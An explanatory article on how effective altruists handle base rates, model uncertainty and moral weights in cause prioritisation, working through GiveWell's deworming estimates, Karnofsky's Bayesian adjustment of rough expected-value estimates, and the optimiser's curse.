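# Base rates, model uncertainty and moral uncertainty in effective altruist cause prioritisation

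## What is being compared, and the kinds of uncertainty involved

Effective altruism is a research field and a social movement whose members try to find out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good, and then act on the answer. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's own website, lists impartiality among the movement's principles, meaning that nobody matters more because they live near the giver or resemble them. The search for good options therefore includes ways to help people in other countries, other species and future generations. "Cause prioritisation" means comparing whole fields of work, not just individual charities.

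Cause prioritisation usually compares global health, farm animal welfare and the reduction of global catastrophic risks, the three areas in which *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) places the movement's main achievements. The standard example in global health is the insecticide-treated net, which protects sleeping children against malaria. In animal welfare it is the campaign to make food companies stop buying eggs from caged hens. Work on catastrophic risks deals with dangers such as pandemics and advanced AI that people can no longer control. It focuses mainly on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

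Funders allocate a good deal of money based on such comparisons. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) and its partner foundation Good Ventures would put $4.5 billion over three years into grants recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health.

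### Expected value and cost-effectiveness

Any of these projects may fail, so comparing them requires a way to account for the chance of success. The usual method is expected value, the average of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure scores +100, relief +90 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would work better. Some philosophers think a decision-maker may also give extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes, but most estimates in effective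 altruism start from the plain average.

A cost-effectiveness estimate divides the expected good by the money. Here is one for malaria nets, with invented round numbers.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Grant | $1,000,000 |
| Cost per child reached | $20 |
| Children reached | 50,000 |
| Years of protection per child | 2 |
| Child-years of protection | 100,000 |
| Yearly chance of dying of malaria without a net | 0.5% |
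| Deaths to expect without nets | 500 |
| Share of those deaths that nets prevent | 40% |
| Deaths averted | 200 |
| Cost per death averted | $5,000 |

The 200 is an expected value. Each year under a net lowers a child's chance of dying by 0.2 percentage points, and nobody will ever know which children would have died without a net. A back-of-the-envelope calculation like this multiplies a few rough guesses to get an order of magnitude. Professional models have many more lines but the same basic structure. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* reduces most of them to the burden of a problem, the effect of the programme on that burden and the cost, all multiplied together.

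The invented answer is close to real ones. GiveWell (2026) reports that it directed $427 million in its 2025 accounting year and estimates that the money will save 86,000 additional lives, or just under $5,000 per life. That figure is an average over everything GiveWell funded, including some programmes that mainly do something other than prevent deaths. A donor needs to know the marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good that the next dollar will do. This may be lower than the average once the best opportunities are funded.

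The same arithmetic applies to a catastrophe. Suppose that $1 million of work on pandemics lowers the chance of a disease killing all 8 billion people by one in 100 million. The expected number of deaths averted is 80, fewer than the nets avert. If the true reduction is one in 10 million, a difference no trial could detect, the expected number is 800, more than the nets avert.

### Doubt about numbers, structure and morality

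Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a calculation whose form one accepts. For nets in Uganda, GiveWell's best guess was that malaria kills 0.6% of children under five each year, with a middle range (the 25th to the 75th percentile) of 0.3% to 0.9%. Several inputs had such ranges, and together they produced a final estimate that nets do 18 times as much good per dollar as handing out cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27 times. Analysts often get the final range by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws every input at random from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

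An input can also be right for one place and wrong for another. Trials of vitamin A supplements found on average 19% fewer deaths among children aged 6 to 59 months. GiveWell expects a reduction of 1% to 11% in the present-day settings it models.

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the calculation has the right structure. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, give a medical example with real data. It concerns two ways to repair a swollen main artery in the abdomen: open surgery, and a newer method that works from inside the blood vessel. The original model put the probability that the newer method was cost-effective, at £20,000 per year of healthy life, at 0.011. That model contained three debatable assumptions:

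- patients in the trial die of heart and circulatory disease at twice the general rate;
- the newer method raises that death rate further in the second year;
- it also raises later deaths from the aneurysm itself.

Dropping one of the three assumptions moved the probability to 0.020, 0.081 or 0.067, depending on which was dropped. Dropping all three moved it to 0.52, or about even. A reader who saw only the first figure would have wrongly thought the matter settled.

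The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is partly a convention. Jackson and colleagues note that one could put all the debatable effects into one large model and treat them as uncertain parameters. They advise against doing this routinely, because large models based on little data predict badly. The distinction still matters in practice because a simulation varies only the quantities included in the model. As GiveWell concedes, if the model omits an important benefit, the best guess and the range around it will both be misleading.

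Hurford, Mecrow and Beard's survey of how effective altruist organisations handle uncertainty describes an estimate whose structure turned out to be flawed. GiveWell made VillageReach, a health charity, its top recommendation from 2009 to 2011, at an estimated $200 to $1,000 per life saved. In 2012 a re-analysis found a large amount of missing data that the first review had not considered, and GiveWell later found other possible explanations for part of the charity's apparent success. Wider ranges on the inputs would have done little to prevent this problem, because the calculation credited the charity with changes that something else may have caused.

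Structural differences between frameworks can also have small effects. Coefficient Giving found in 2022 that the same grants came out 18% more cost-effective under its own framework than under GiveWell's. GiveWell discounts evidence more heavily but counts more side benefits.

Moral uncertainty would remain even if every fact were known. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Alice, who has £20. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant or buy four bed nets that will protect eight children for two years. She knows exactly what each choice will bring about, but she does not know whether she is obliged to buy the nets, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. In cause prioritisation, moral uncertainty is more often about moral weights, meaning how much one kind of benefit counts relative to another.

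GiveWell (2025) measures benefits in units, where one unit is the good of doubling one person's consumption for a year. In early 2019, when its weights came mainly from the personal values of its staff, averting a child's death counted for 48 units and an adult's for 85. GiveWell then paid for a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. They valued children's lives much more than its staff had, and GiveWell reset both weights to 100. It has since varied the weights by age, partly based on a survey of about 70 large donors, and averting a five-year-old's death now counts for 134. GiveWell calls the approach unsatisfactory and says it lacks a clear rationale.

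### Credence, prior, base rate and the averaging rule

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). A prior is the probability, or spread of probabilities, someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account.

GiveWell's work on insecticide resistance shows what happens without a prior. Tests of whether mosquitoes survive the insecticide are very noisy, and in many countries individual results range from 0% to 100%. Taking each country's average at face value, GiveWell marked down the effectiveness of nets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. Most people would expect neighbouring countries to have similar mosquitoes, and GiveWell decided to use that expectation as a prior to bring the two figures closer together. How far an estimate should move towards the prior depends on how noisy it is, and the deworming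 case gives the formula.

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases, and it is often the best source for a prior. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used journal retraction rates to get a prior for the chance that a respectable scientific argument has a serious flaw. The raw rate in a large medical database was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. They regard this as a lower bound, since not every flawed paper is retracted.

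With these terms in hand, the rule for model uncertainty is short. The all-things-considered estimate is the sum, over all the models one takes seriously, of the credence in each model times what that model says:

estimate = (credence in model 1 × answer of model 1) + (credence in model 2 × answer of model 2) + …

The credences must add up to 1. The invented net calculation gave 200 deaths averted per $1 million. A critic argues that if the charity does not buy the nets, the government or another donor will buy most of them, so the grant averts only 50 deaths. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in the first model and 0.3 in the critic's should expect 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155 deaths averted per $1 million. GiveWell reduced its Uganda estimate by a third because of this concern.

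Now suppose the rival model differs in another way. Nets also kill mosquitoes, which protects neighbours who have no net, and a model that counts the neighbours gives 300. With the same credences, the estimate is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 300 = 230, so doubt about the first model has raised it. The average always lies between the models' answers, so doubt moves an estimate towards the alternatives' answers, which may be higher or lower.

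Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed can greatly raise a very small probability estimate. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and the catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand in that case, the overall probability is 0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the argument is flawed. They add that the same doubt lowers extremely high estimates.

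When applying the rule, a donor with a fixed budget should average the good done, not the cost per unit of good. In the critic's example, the two models imply costs of $5,000 and $20,000 per death averted, and the probability-weighted average of those costs is $9,500. But $1 million would avert 155 deaths in expectation, or about $6,450 per death, and this is the figure relevant to the donor's choice.

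The credences also come from different sources. Jackson and colleagues weight each surgical model by how well it fits the trial results, with a penalty for complexity. Nothing similar exists for most questions about hens or human extinction, so the credences there are judgements. It is harder still to say what to expect if every model on the list is wrong. GiveWell uses one best-guess model instead of a weighted sum, and considers expert opinion and the grantee's track record alongside it, often without converting them into the same units.

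### Why a moral weight carries its errors through in full

The calculation for nets gave a number of deaths averted. To compare nets with cash or with cage-free eggs, we have to multiply that number by a weight for the value of each life. At 100 units per child's life, 200 deaths averted are worth 20,000 units. At the weight GiveWell used in early 2019, they are worth 9,600 units, although the evidence about the nets is the same. An error in the weight changes the value of the lives saved by the same factor, however good the evidence for the 200 deaths averted.

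This is true of any number in a chain of multiplications, including the malaria death rate. Moral weights differ in that no trial can correct them and they matter most in comparisons between causes. The weight placed on a child's life cancels out when comparing two charities that both hand out nets, but not when comparing nets with cash. GiveWell expects that if it doubled the value it places on consumption, some programmes that raise incomes would clear its funding bar, and it would fund fewer programmes that save lives. In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, it gave the influence of the weights on its estimates as a reason to fund new survey pilots.

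The plausible weights for animals are much further apart. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $1 million of campaigning spares a million hens one year each in a cage, and that each child's death counts as the loss of 60 years of life, which makes the nets worth 12,000 human life-years. If a hen's year out of the cage counts for a hundredth of a human life-year, the campaign is worth 10,000 and the two options are nearly equal. At a thousandth, the campaign is worth 1,000, a twelfth as much as the nets. At a tenth, it is worth 100,000, more than eight times as much as the nets. One can average over these weights too, but averaging is only one of several aggregation methods, which are rules for turning rival moral views, and the credence in each, into one decision.

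## Deworming: when a very good estimate should be marked down

Parasitic worms infect children through soil and water in places with poor sanitation. The drugs that kill the worms are cheap and have only minor side effects, so mass deworming programmes treat every child in a school without testing for infection. A widely quoted estimate of the value of this work comes from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a reference book published in 2006 by the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two partners. DCP2 estimated that treating soil-transmitted worms costs $3.41 for each disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) prevented, where a DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. At that price, a dollar of deworming buys as much health as about $34 of family planning or more than $90 of treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Only hygiene promotion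 looked like better value among the book's interventions.

### The errors behind the $3.41

GiveWell doubted the figure, partly because another study had put the cost at $280. Its staff corresponded with six scholars over several months before they obtained the spreadsheet and could follow the calculation. In 2011, GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* listed five mistakes. Correcting all five raised the estimated cost from $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY, nearly a hundred times as much.

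Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from one symptom of one infection, lasting cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. Three of the five mistakes exaggerated it. These are the entries for Latin American children aged 5 to 14:

| Mistake | In the spreadsheet | Correct | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting children at risk as ill | everyone at risk has the symptom | about 5% of those at risk have it | 20 times |
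| Dividing by the wrong population | 45,060 children out of 208,530 | 45,060 children out of 1,000,000 | about 5 times |
| Using another symptom's severity | 0.463 (0 is full health, 1 is death) | 0.024 | about 19 times |

Together, these mistakes overstated the harm from the symptom by a factor of about 1,850. Correcting them raised the cost per DALY by much less because the spreadsheet exaggerated the other symptoms less. The third mistake came from the official list of severity weights, which had swapped two roundworm symptoms, as one of the scholars behind the list confirmed to GiveWell.

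A rough check would have exposed the problem. If 22% of Latin America's 110 million children in this age group had a symptom of that severity, they would lose 11.2 million DALYs a year. The official total of DALYs lost to roundworm was 31,000 for that group and 915,000 for the whole world. The chapter had 18 authors, and many people cited the figure over the next five years. GiveWell guessed that nobody noticed the error because few readers know what a plausible cost per DALY is.

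GiveWell also thought the corrected figure was too harsh, because the book had deliberately left out long-term effects. Its own best estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY, roughly 9 to 23 times the published cost, which would still make deworming a promising programme.

### Karnofsky's correction

Shortly before GiveWell published the errors, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had argued that donors should mark such figures down even when they know of no error. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) addressed people who treat a rough estimate as the expected value because it is as likely to be too high as too low. One of its examples came from Will Crouch (now William MacAskill), who had pointed out that the charity Deworm the World spent 74% of its money on deworming programmes. Even if it wasted all the rest, the cost would be $3.4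 ÷ 0.74, or about $4.6 per DALY, which was still excellent. This calculation allowed for waste but not for a mistake in the $3.4 itself, which contained the hundredfold error.

Karnofsky gives the example of choosing between two restaurants, one with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 and then took the mean. The same formula gives the first restaurant (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or about 3.97, and the second about 4.70. The imaginary reviews are the prior, and they count for less as real reviews accumulate.

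A charity estimate has no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the likely error instead. Suppose that both the prior and the error follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and measure the spread of each by its standard deviation. About two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the middle. The variance is the standard deviation squared. The physicist Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request. The corrected value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance:

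corrected value = (prior mean × 1/prior variance + estimate × 1/error variance) ÷ (1/prior variance + 1/error variance)

Let 0 stand for the good done by an average charity and 1 for the good done by a charity one standard deviation better, which puts it in the top 16%. Suppose someone's estimate of a charity's value, X, is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The true value could then easily be 0 or 2X.

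1. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1, so its weight is 1.
2. The estimate is X and its error variance is X², so its weight is 1/X².
3. The weighted sum is 0 × 1 + X × 1/X² = 1/X.
4. The weights add up to 1 + 1/X², which equals (X² + 1)/X².
5. Dividing the third line by the fourth gives X/(X² + 1).

The corrected value peaks at 0.5, when X = 1. At X = 10 it is 10/101, or about 0.1, so a rough estimate that is ten times as large ends up with a corrected value about a fifth as large. This happens because the error grows with the estimate. Taken alone, an estimate of 1 implies that the true value is probably between 0 and 2, while an estimate of 10 implies only that it is probably between 0 and 20, which gives very little reason to change one's prior belief.

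Under Karnofsky's formula, the corrected value of an estimate X falls as X rises, to just under 1/X. Many would instead say that even if the calculation is 99.99% likely to be worthless, the expected value is still 0.0001X, which becomes enormous if X is large enough. Karnofsky presented his result as an answer to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by threatening an unimaginably large harm.

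Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, also from 2011, that when information is poor, a donor gains more from checking a charity's story from several angles than from finding a charity with a higher headline figure. If four independent estimates, each as rough as the first, all come out at X, their combined error is half that of one, and the corrected value can reach 1 instead of 0.5. The checks have to be independent because two cost-effectiveness models that use the same background data will tend to share mistakes.

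Some readers thought Karnofsky was rejecting expected value itself. Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can, replied that the argument was really against treating raw numbers as expected values. Amodei read it as a more general practical warning that expected value may be the right goal, but writing out probabilities and payoffs is often a poor way to reach it. That is close to Karnofsky's own position. He thought donors could rarely put the prior into numbers, and he preferred openly stating an intuition to using a formula that left out most of what he knew. He admitted that going with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe.

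### How much depends on the bell curve

Ord and the other critics agreed that a noisy estimate should move towards the prior. The more surprising claim is that beyond some point a higher rough estimate should leave the donor *less* impressed. This claim depends on both of Karnofsky's special assumptions, that the error grows in proportion to the estimate and that the prior is shaped like a bell curve.

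If the size of the error doesn't depend on the estimate X, the corrected value is a fixed fraction of X and keeps rising as X rises. Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as X and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. With an error of X/2, the corrected value still peaks, but at a larger X and a higher value. With an error of the square root of X, the corrected value is X/(X + 1), which rises towards 1 and never falls. Karnofsky defended his assumption by arguing that, for back-of-the-envelope calculations, the chance that the charity is really no better than average stays constant. That chance is 16% in his model, and it stays constant only if the error is proportional to X. Proportional error is plausible for a product of five guesses but much less so for a large trial.

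The shape of the prior matters more. Under a bell curve, the chance of a charity being 10 standard deviations above average is less than one in 10²². A fat-tailed prior, such as the Cauchy distribution, allows for rare but enormous successes. The Cauchy looks like a bell curve in the middle, but with a scale of 1 it gives about a 3% chance of a value above 10. The table shows how each prior changes a rough estimate X.

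| Rough estimate X | Bell-curve prior, error X | Bell-curve prior, error X/2 | Cauchy prior, error X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

With the Cauchy prior the correction is still severe, and an estimate of 100 shrinks to less than 1. But a higher estimate never lowers the corrected value, which levels off at about 0.95 because the prior chance of a value as large as X falls roughly in proportion to 1/X, cancelling the growth in X. With an even fatter tail the corrected value would rise without limit. So the dispute between Karnofsky and the people who say "even at 0.01% it's worth it" is about how quickly the chance of a huge effect falls as the supposed effect gets bigger. When Karnofsky objected that Ord's own paper on flawed arguments used a flat discount of this sort, Ord answered that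 the paper was consistent with Bayesian reasoning and used a different prior, for good reasons.

Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, argued that the bell curve is plainly wrong for charity as a whole. Vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Someone with a bell-curve prior could never believe this, because they would always think fraud or error more likely than such an effective charity. They also couldn't believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination did vastly more good than ordinary giving. Karnofsky agreed that a bell curve over lives saved was unreasonable and proposed one over the logarithm of the effect (a log-normal prior), so that a charity ten times better than average is one step away and a charity a hundred times better is two steps away. Ord thought that even this prior gave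 too little probability to extremely effective charities and none to programmes that do harm.

The width of the prior can matter as much as its shape. A commenter, David Barry, took a rough DCP2 figure of $100 per life saved for schistosomiasis charities and assumed it described the best 5% of them. If 95% of such charities lie within a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If the range is ten-thousandfold, saving a life costs a typical charity about $4,500. Barry guessed that GiveWell and Giving What We Can disagreed about deworming charities largely because they assumed different ranges.

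### Does the correction defeat charities that work on extinction?

Karnofsky had argued against the view that charities working to prevent human extinction must be best because the stakes are so high that any chance of success is enough. Shulman replied with the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a long future, some past work to protect it was immensely cost-effective. Astronomers, for example, spent a few million dollars a year to track 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. But under a thin-tailed prior, no charity can be immensely cost-effective, so it would follow that humanity has no long future, which is an absurd conclusion to draw from a prior about charities.

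Nick Beckstead, another philosopher, accepted that a donor should move estimates towards a prior and that a wildly high estimate can be evidence against a charity. He thought Karnofsky's prior was fairly reasonable for health charities in poor countries, where there is some information about how results are distributed. But he did not think it could show that work on preventing extinction is less cost-effective than those charities. A later reply on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, also argued that the adjustment does not defeat the case for existential-risk charity.

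Karnofsky replied to Beckstead that philanthropy has some mechanisms that make it efficient, enough to make him sceptical of any sufficiently large claim about a donation's impact. He also considered all giving opportunities an important reference class, so he applied what he had learned in the sectors he had examined to those he had not. Beckstead noted on LessWrong that Karnofsky had never claimed in general that the adjustment defeats the case for existential-risk charity, and had explicitly opposed only arguments of the "if there's even a chance" kind. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, in which Karnofsky set out to clarify the earlier posts, objects to treating a well-understood calculation and a poorly understood one as equivalent just because they produce the same expected value.

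The critics seem right that the formula is not a general rule about charity, since it would prevent someone from recognising the success of smallpox vaccination. But a fat-tailed prior does not make a rough estimate reliable, as the last column of the table shows, so a donor who wants to act on a very large figure still has to explain why the error is smaller than it looks. Deworming is an easier case because GiveWell had a trial and there was other evidence from which to build a prior.

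### Earnings in Kenya and the 87% discount

By 2013 the argument for deworming no longer rested on the DCP2 figures. A guest writer on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2013) worked through GiveWell's spreadsheets, found another, much smaller error in the DCP2 one, and realised that GiveWell was recommending deworming because it might improve children's development. That benefit would appear years later as higher income, so cash transfers were the natural comparison. The writer thought deworming was "not the obvious winner" against them.

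The evidence about income comes almost entirely from one experiment. Between 1998 and 2003 a project in western Kenya phased in deworming school by school, and pupils in the treatment schools received on average 2.4 more years of it. Researchers surveyed the pupils about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021) found that two to three additional years of deworming raised consumption by 14% and hourly earnings by 13%. They calculated an annual return of 37%, which they describe as conservative.

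An effect of that size is hard to explain, because deworming barely changes the things that might make a child earn more as an adult. A GiveWell staff paper, *Deworming replicability adjustment*, last updated in 2018, examines three of them. For weight, three reviews of trials are consistent with a gain of about 0.1 kg per child, which a GiveWell model converts into 0.1% more adult income. For cognition, the best trial found almost no effect, though its margin of error was wide. For schooling, the Kenyan pupils completed 0.15 more grades, with a standard error nearly as large. The paper uses each pathway in turn as the prior and updates it with the income results. The share of the measured effect that remains is 4% for weight, 14% for cognition and 16% for schooling. The paper adopts the highest figure, since only one pathway has to be real. It does not adjust for study quality or for interactions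 between the pathways.

Later work on nutrition has not removed the puzzle. *Meta-analysis and public policy*, a 2024 re-examination of the trials, finds that $1,000 of mass deworming adds a total of 144.6 kg to children's weight where worms are common, several times what school meals add for the same money. At $0.68 per child per year, that is again about 0.1 kg per child. The paper's case for deworming is that it is cheap, and GiveWell agrees that it is.

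GiveWell's current discount combines an analysis like the staff paper's with a less formal update and a qualitative judgement. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen puts the measured effect, averaged over the surveys, at 0.109 on the logarithm of income, or roughly 11%. The prior is about 1%, a weighted average of what the various mechanisms could plausibly deliver. The best guess after seeing the trial is about 1.4%. GiveWell divides 1.4 by 10.9 to get a replicability adjustment of 13%, which is a discount of 87%.

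Under Karnofsky's formula, a prior of 1% and a measurement of 10.9% give an answer of 1.4% only if the measurement gets a weight of about 4% and the prior 96%. The staff paper's 90% confidence interval for an earlier version of the income result ran from 4.5% to 23%, which implies a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. A weight of 4% would then correspond to a prior with a standard deviation of a little over 1 point. So GiveWell is behaving as if it were quite sure, before seeing any income data, that the effect was between slightly negative and about 3%.

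GiveWell makes a second large deduction for every programme in a place with fewer worms than the Kenyan trial, where they were unusually common, partly because of the weather pattern El Niño. On its measure, which gives heavy infections more weight, 5.19% of people in Kenya were infected before deworming began, compared with 1.29% in the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. After both deductions, the expected income gain in these programmes is smaller than 1.4%, but even a small rise in income over a whole working life can be worth a great deal when treatment costs less than a dollar per child per year.

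### Benefits that fade

GiveWell's model assumed that the income gain starts eight years after treatment and stays constant for 40 years. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that evaluates charities by their effect on reported happiness, tried to reproduce the model and found that the survey data did not fit the assumption of a constant gain. *Deworming and decay*, the institute's report, estimates that the gain shrinks by about 12% a year. Over 40 years this removes 60% of the benefit, which would have put nearly all of the deworming charities that GiveWell recommended below its bar of 10 times the value of cash transfers.

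GiveWell already knew about the pattern. It told the Institute that it had a strong prior in favour of a constant effect, since better schooling or cognition should raise earnings for life, and that the 87% discount was already severe. The Institute was not convinced. The surveys are the only long-run data on the question, and its own reviews of cash transfers and psychotherapy had found effects that faded. It also objected that a general allowance for doubt should not absorb a specific fault discovered later. Assuming a constant effect and no discount, the total benefit in GiveWell's units is 0.885. Fading reduces this to 0.354, and the 87% discount then reduces it to about 0.047, well under half of the 0.115 that GiveWell was using. The Institute added that if GiveWell's estimate rested almost entirely on prior beliefs, GiveWell should say so plainly.

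In its first response, GiveWell accepted that it should adjust the model and expected to lower its estimate by 10% to 30%. It estimated that if it had made the change in 2019, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less to deworming since then, out of $55 million. Cohen's full analysis followed in 2023. He doubted that the decline was entirely real, because many participants were still at school at the first survey and the later surveys counted farm profits that the first had left out. He also found ten studies of other childhood programmes that had measured adult income more than once. Three suggested that effects fade, two that they grow, and five were mixed. He therefore kept a constant 1% as the prior and updated it separately for each survey.

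| Years after treatment | Measured effect on log income | Share that GiveWell keeps | Best guess for the gain in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.234 | 7% | about 1.6% |
| 15 | 0.185 | 8% | about 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.066 | 19% | about 1.3% |

The largest measured effect gets the heaviest discount, much as Karnofsky's argument implies, but it remains the highest. Because each estimate moves most of the way to the same prior, a decline that looks steep in the raw data becomes gentle. Extended to 40 years, this version gives a total benefit of 0.093 instead of 0.115, about a fifth less. Cohen gave equal credence to this reading and the old one, in which the three surveys are noisy measurements of a constant effect, and so reduced the estimate by 10%.

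The gap between 60% and 10% therefore has little to do with arithmetic. If one trusts the surveys enough to believe in the fading, it is odd to distrust them so much on the size of the effect. Cohen's method is at least consistent, because it applies the same scepticism to both. But his answer depends almost entirely on the 1% prior and the assumption that it is constant, which confirms the Institute's complaint. Cohen concedes that the second is weakly supported, calling his review of the ten studies shallow and the 50% weight highly subjective. The Institute's overall opinion did not change much. Its follow-up, *A can of worms*, uses the same Kenyan surveys and finds a small effect on long-term happiness that is not statistically significant and seems to turn negative over time.

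### What GiveWell funds now

GiveWell removed its four deworming programmes from its list of top charities in 2022. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reported that GiveWell still considered them highly cost-effective, because they cost so little and had a small chance of producing large income gains, but now wanted more certainty from a top charity than deworming could offer. The 87% discount had already marked the estimate down for weak evidence, so the removal reflected an additional preference for confidence over expected value.

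Since then GiveWell has been leaving deworming. In June 2023 GiveWell (2023) made a final grant of $1.5 million for programmes in Burundi and Mauritania, reasoning that its researchers' time would do more good on larger opportunities. In May 2025 GiveWell (2025) gave $1.4 million to Deworm the World but said deworming was no longer a high priority. The grant continues support in four Nigerian states, where GiveWell's last estimate was 11 to 15 times the value of cash. It also pays for a final year in Kenya and in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, where the estimate was 10 times, right at its funding bar. Malaria, vaccination, malnutrition and safe water received the largest shares of GiveWell's (2026) grants over the year.

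In Kenya, the programme's success has made the estimate unreliable. Soil-transmitted worms infected 32.3% of the children surveyed in 2012 and 5.8% about nine years later, a fall of 82%. GiveWell's model values each further year of treatment by assuming that infections would otherwise return to their old level, but GiveWell does not know how far they would rise. Correcting for noise in the earnings data would not remove this doubt, which is about the structure of the model.

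A similar problem arises in India, where it is unclear how much deworming coverage would have risen without GiveWell's help. GiveWell has spent about $10 million since 2013 on helping Indian states run their national deworming day. In the states with usable data, coverage rose from about 55% to 80% within three years. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) calculates that the grants were about 25 times as good as cash if the help caused the whole increase. Its best guess is 8 times, with a middle range of 2 to 16, after allowing for improvement the states might have made alone and for conflicts between government data and independent surveys. The review did not revisit the income assumptions, so any error in the 1.4% figure also affects the estimate of 8 times.

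The Kenyan researchers also reported, in *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming*, a 2023 working paper, that children born to the dewormed pupils were 22% less likely to die before age five. Walker, Asman and colleagues (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix*, put the reduction at 23%, from 74 deaths per 1,000 births to about 57, with a standard error of 7. If this is right, it could be worth more than the income gains. But both results come from the same schools and random assignment, so any accidental difference between the two groups of schools in 1998 would affect both, and the mortality result cannot count as an independent check in Karnofsky's sense.

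The next evidence on income will come from a fifth survey of the pupils. *Pre-analysis Plan* (2025), published that September, sets out the analysis for part of it. Cohen expects GiveWell to update when the results arrive, though the change may be small. If the new survey is about as noisy as the earlier ones and GiveWell keeps its present prior, a measured gain of 10% would raise the best guess from 1.4% to about 1.7%, and a gain of zero would lower it to a little under 1.4%.

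## Ranking many charities: why the top estimate is usually too high

GiveWell estimates how much good a dollar does in deworming and many other programmes, across many countries, and funds those with the highest estimates. The discount for deworming dealt with the noise in one estimate, but picking the highest of many noisy estimates causes a further problem, the optimiser's curse. The top-ranked programme tends to do less good than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average.

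Suppose, with invented numbers, that three charities each save 100 lives per $1 million. An evaluator's estimate for each is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150, and the evaluator picks the charity with the highest estimate. Of the 27 equally likely combinations, 19 have a highest estimate of 150, 7 have 100 and 1 has 50. The average winning estimate is (19 × 150 + 7 × 100 + 1 × 50) ÷ 27, or about 133 lives, a third more than the charity will save. With ten charities, the average is 149.

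The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their example also used three options, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Because of a simulation mistake, most of their original figures for how far the top-ranked option falls short of its estimate were much too low. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the correct figures. All columns except the last are in standard deviations of the error.

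| Gap between each option and the next | Average shortfall, first version | Average shortfall, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse fades when one option is far ahead, because that option does not need luck to win.

Choosing the charity with the highest estimate may still be the right decision. As the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the mistake is expecting the result to match the estimate. This matters to a donor comparing the top-ranked charities in two fields, especially if one field has many more candidates or much worse data.

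### When some estimates are noisier than others

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated an evaluator ranking 30 charities. The charities' true effects followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, an overestimate of roughly 25%. The top-ranked charity was the best one in slightly more than half of the runs.

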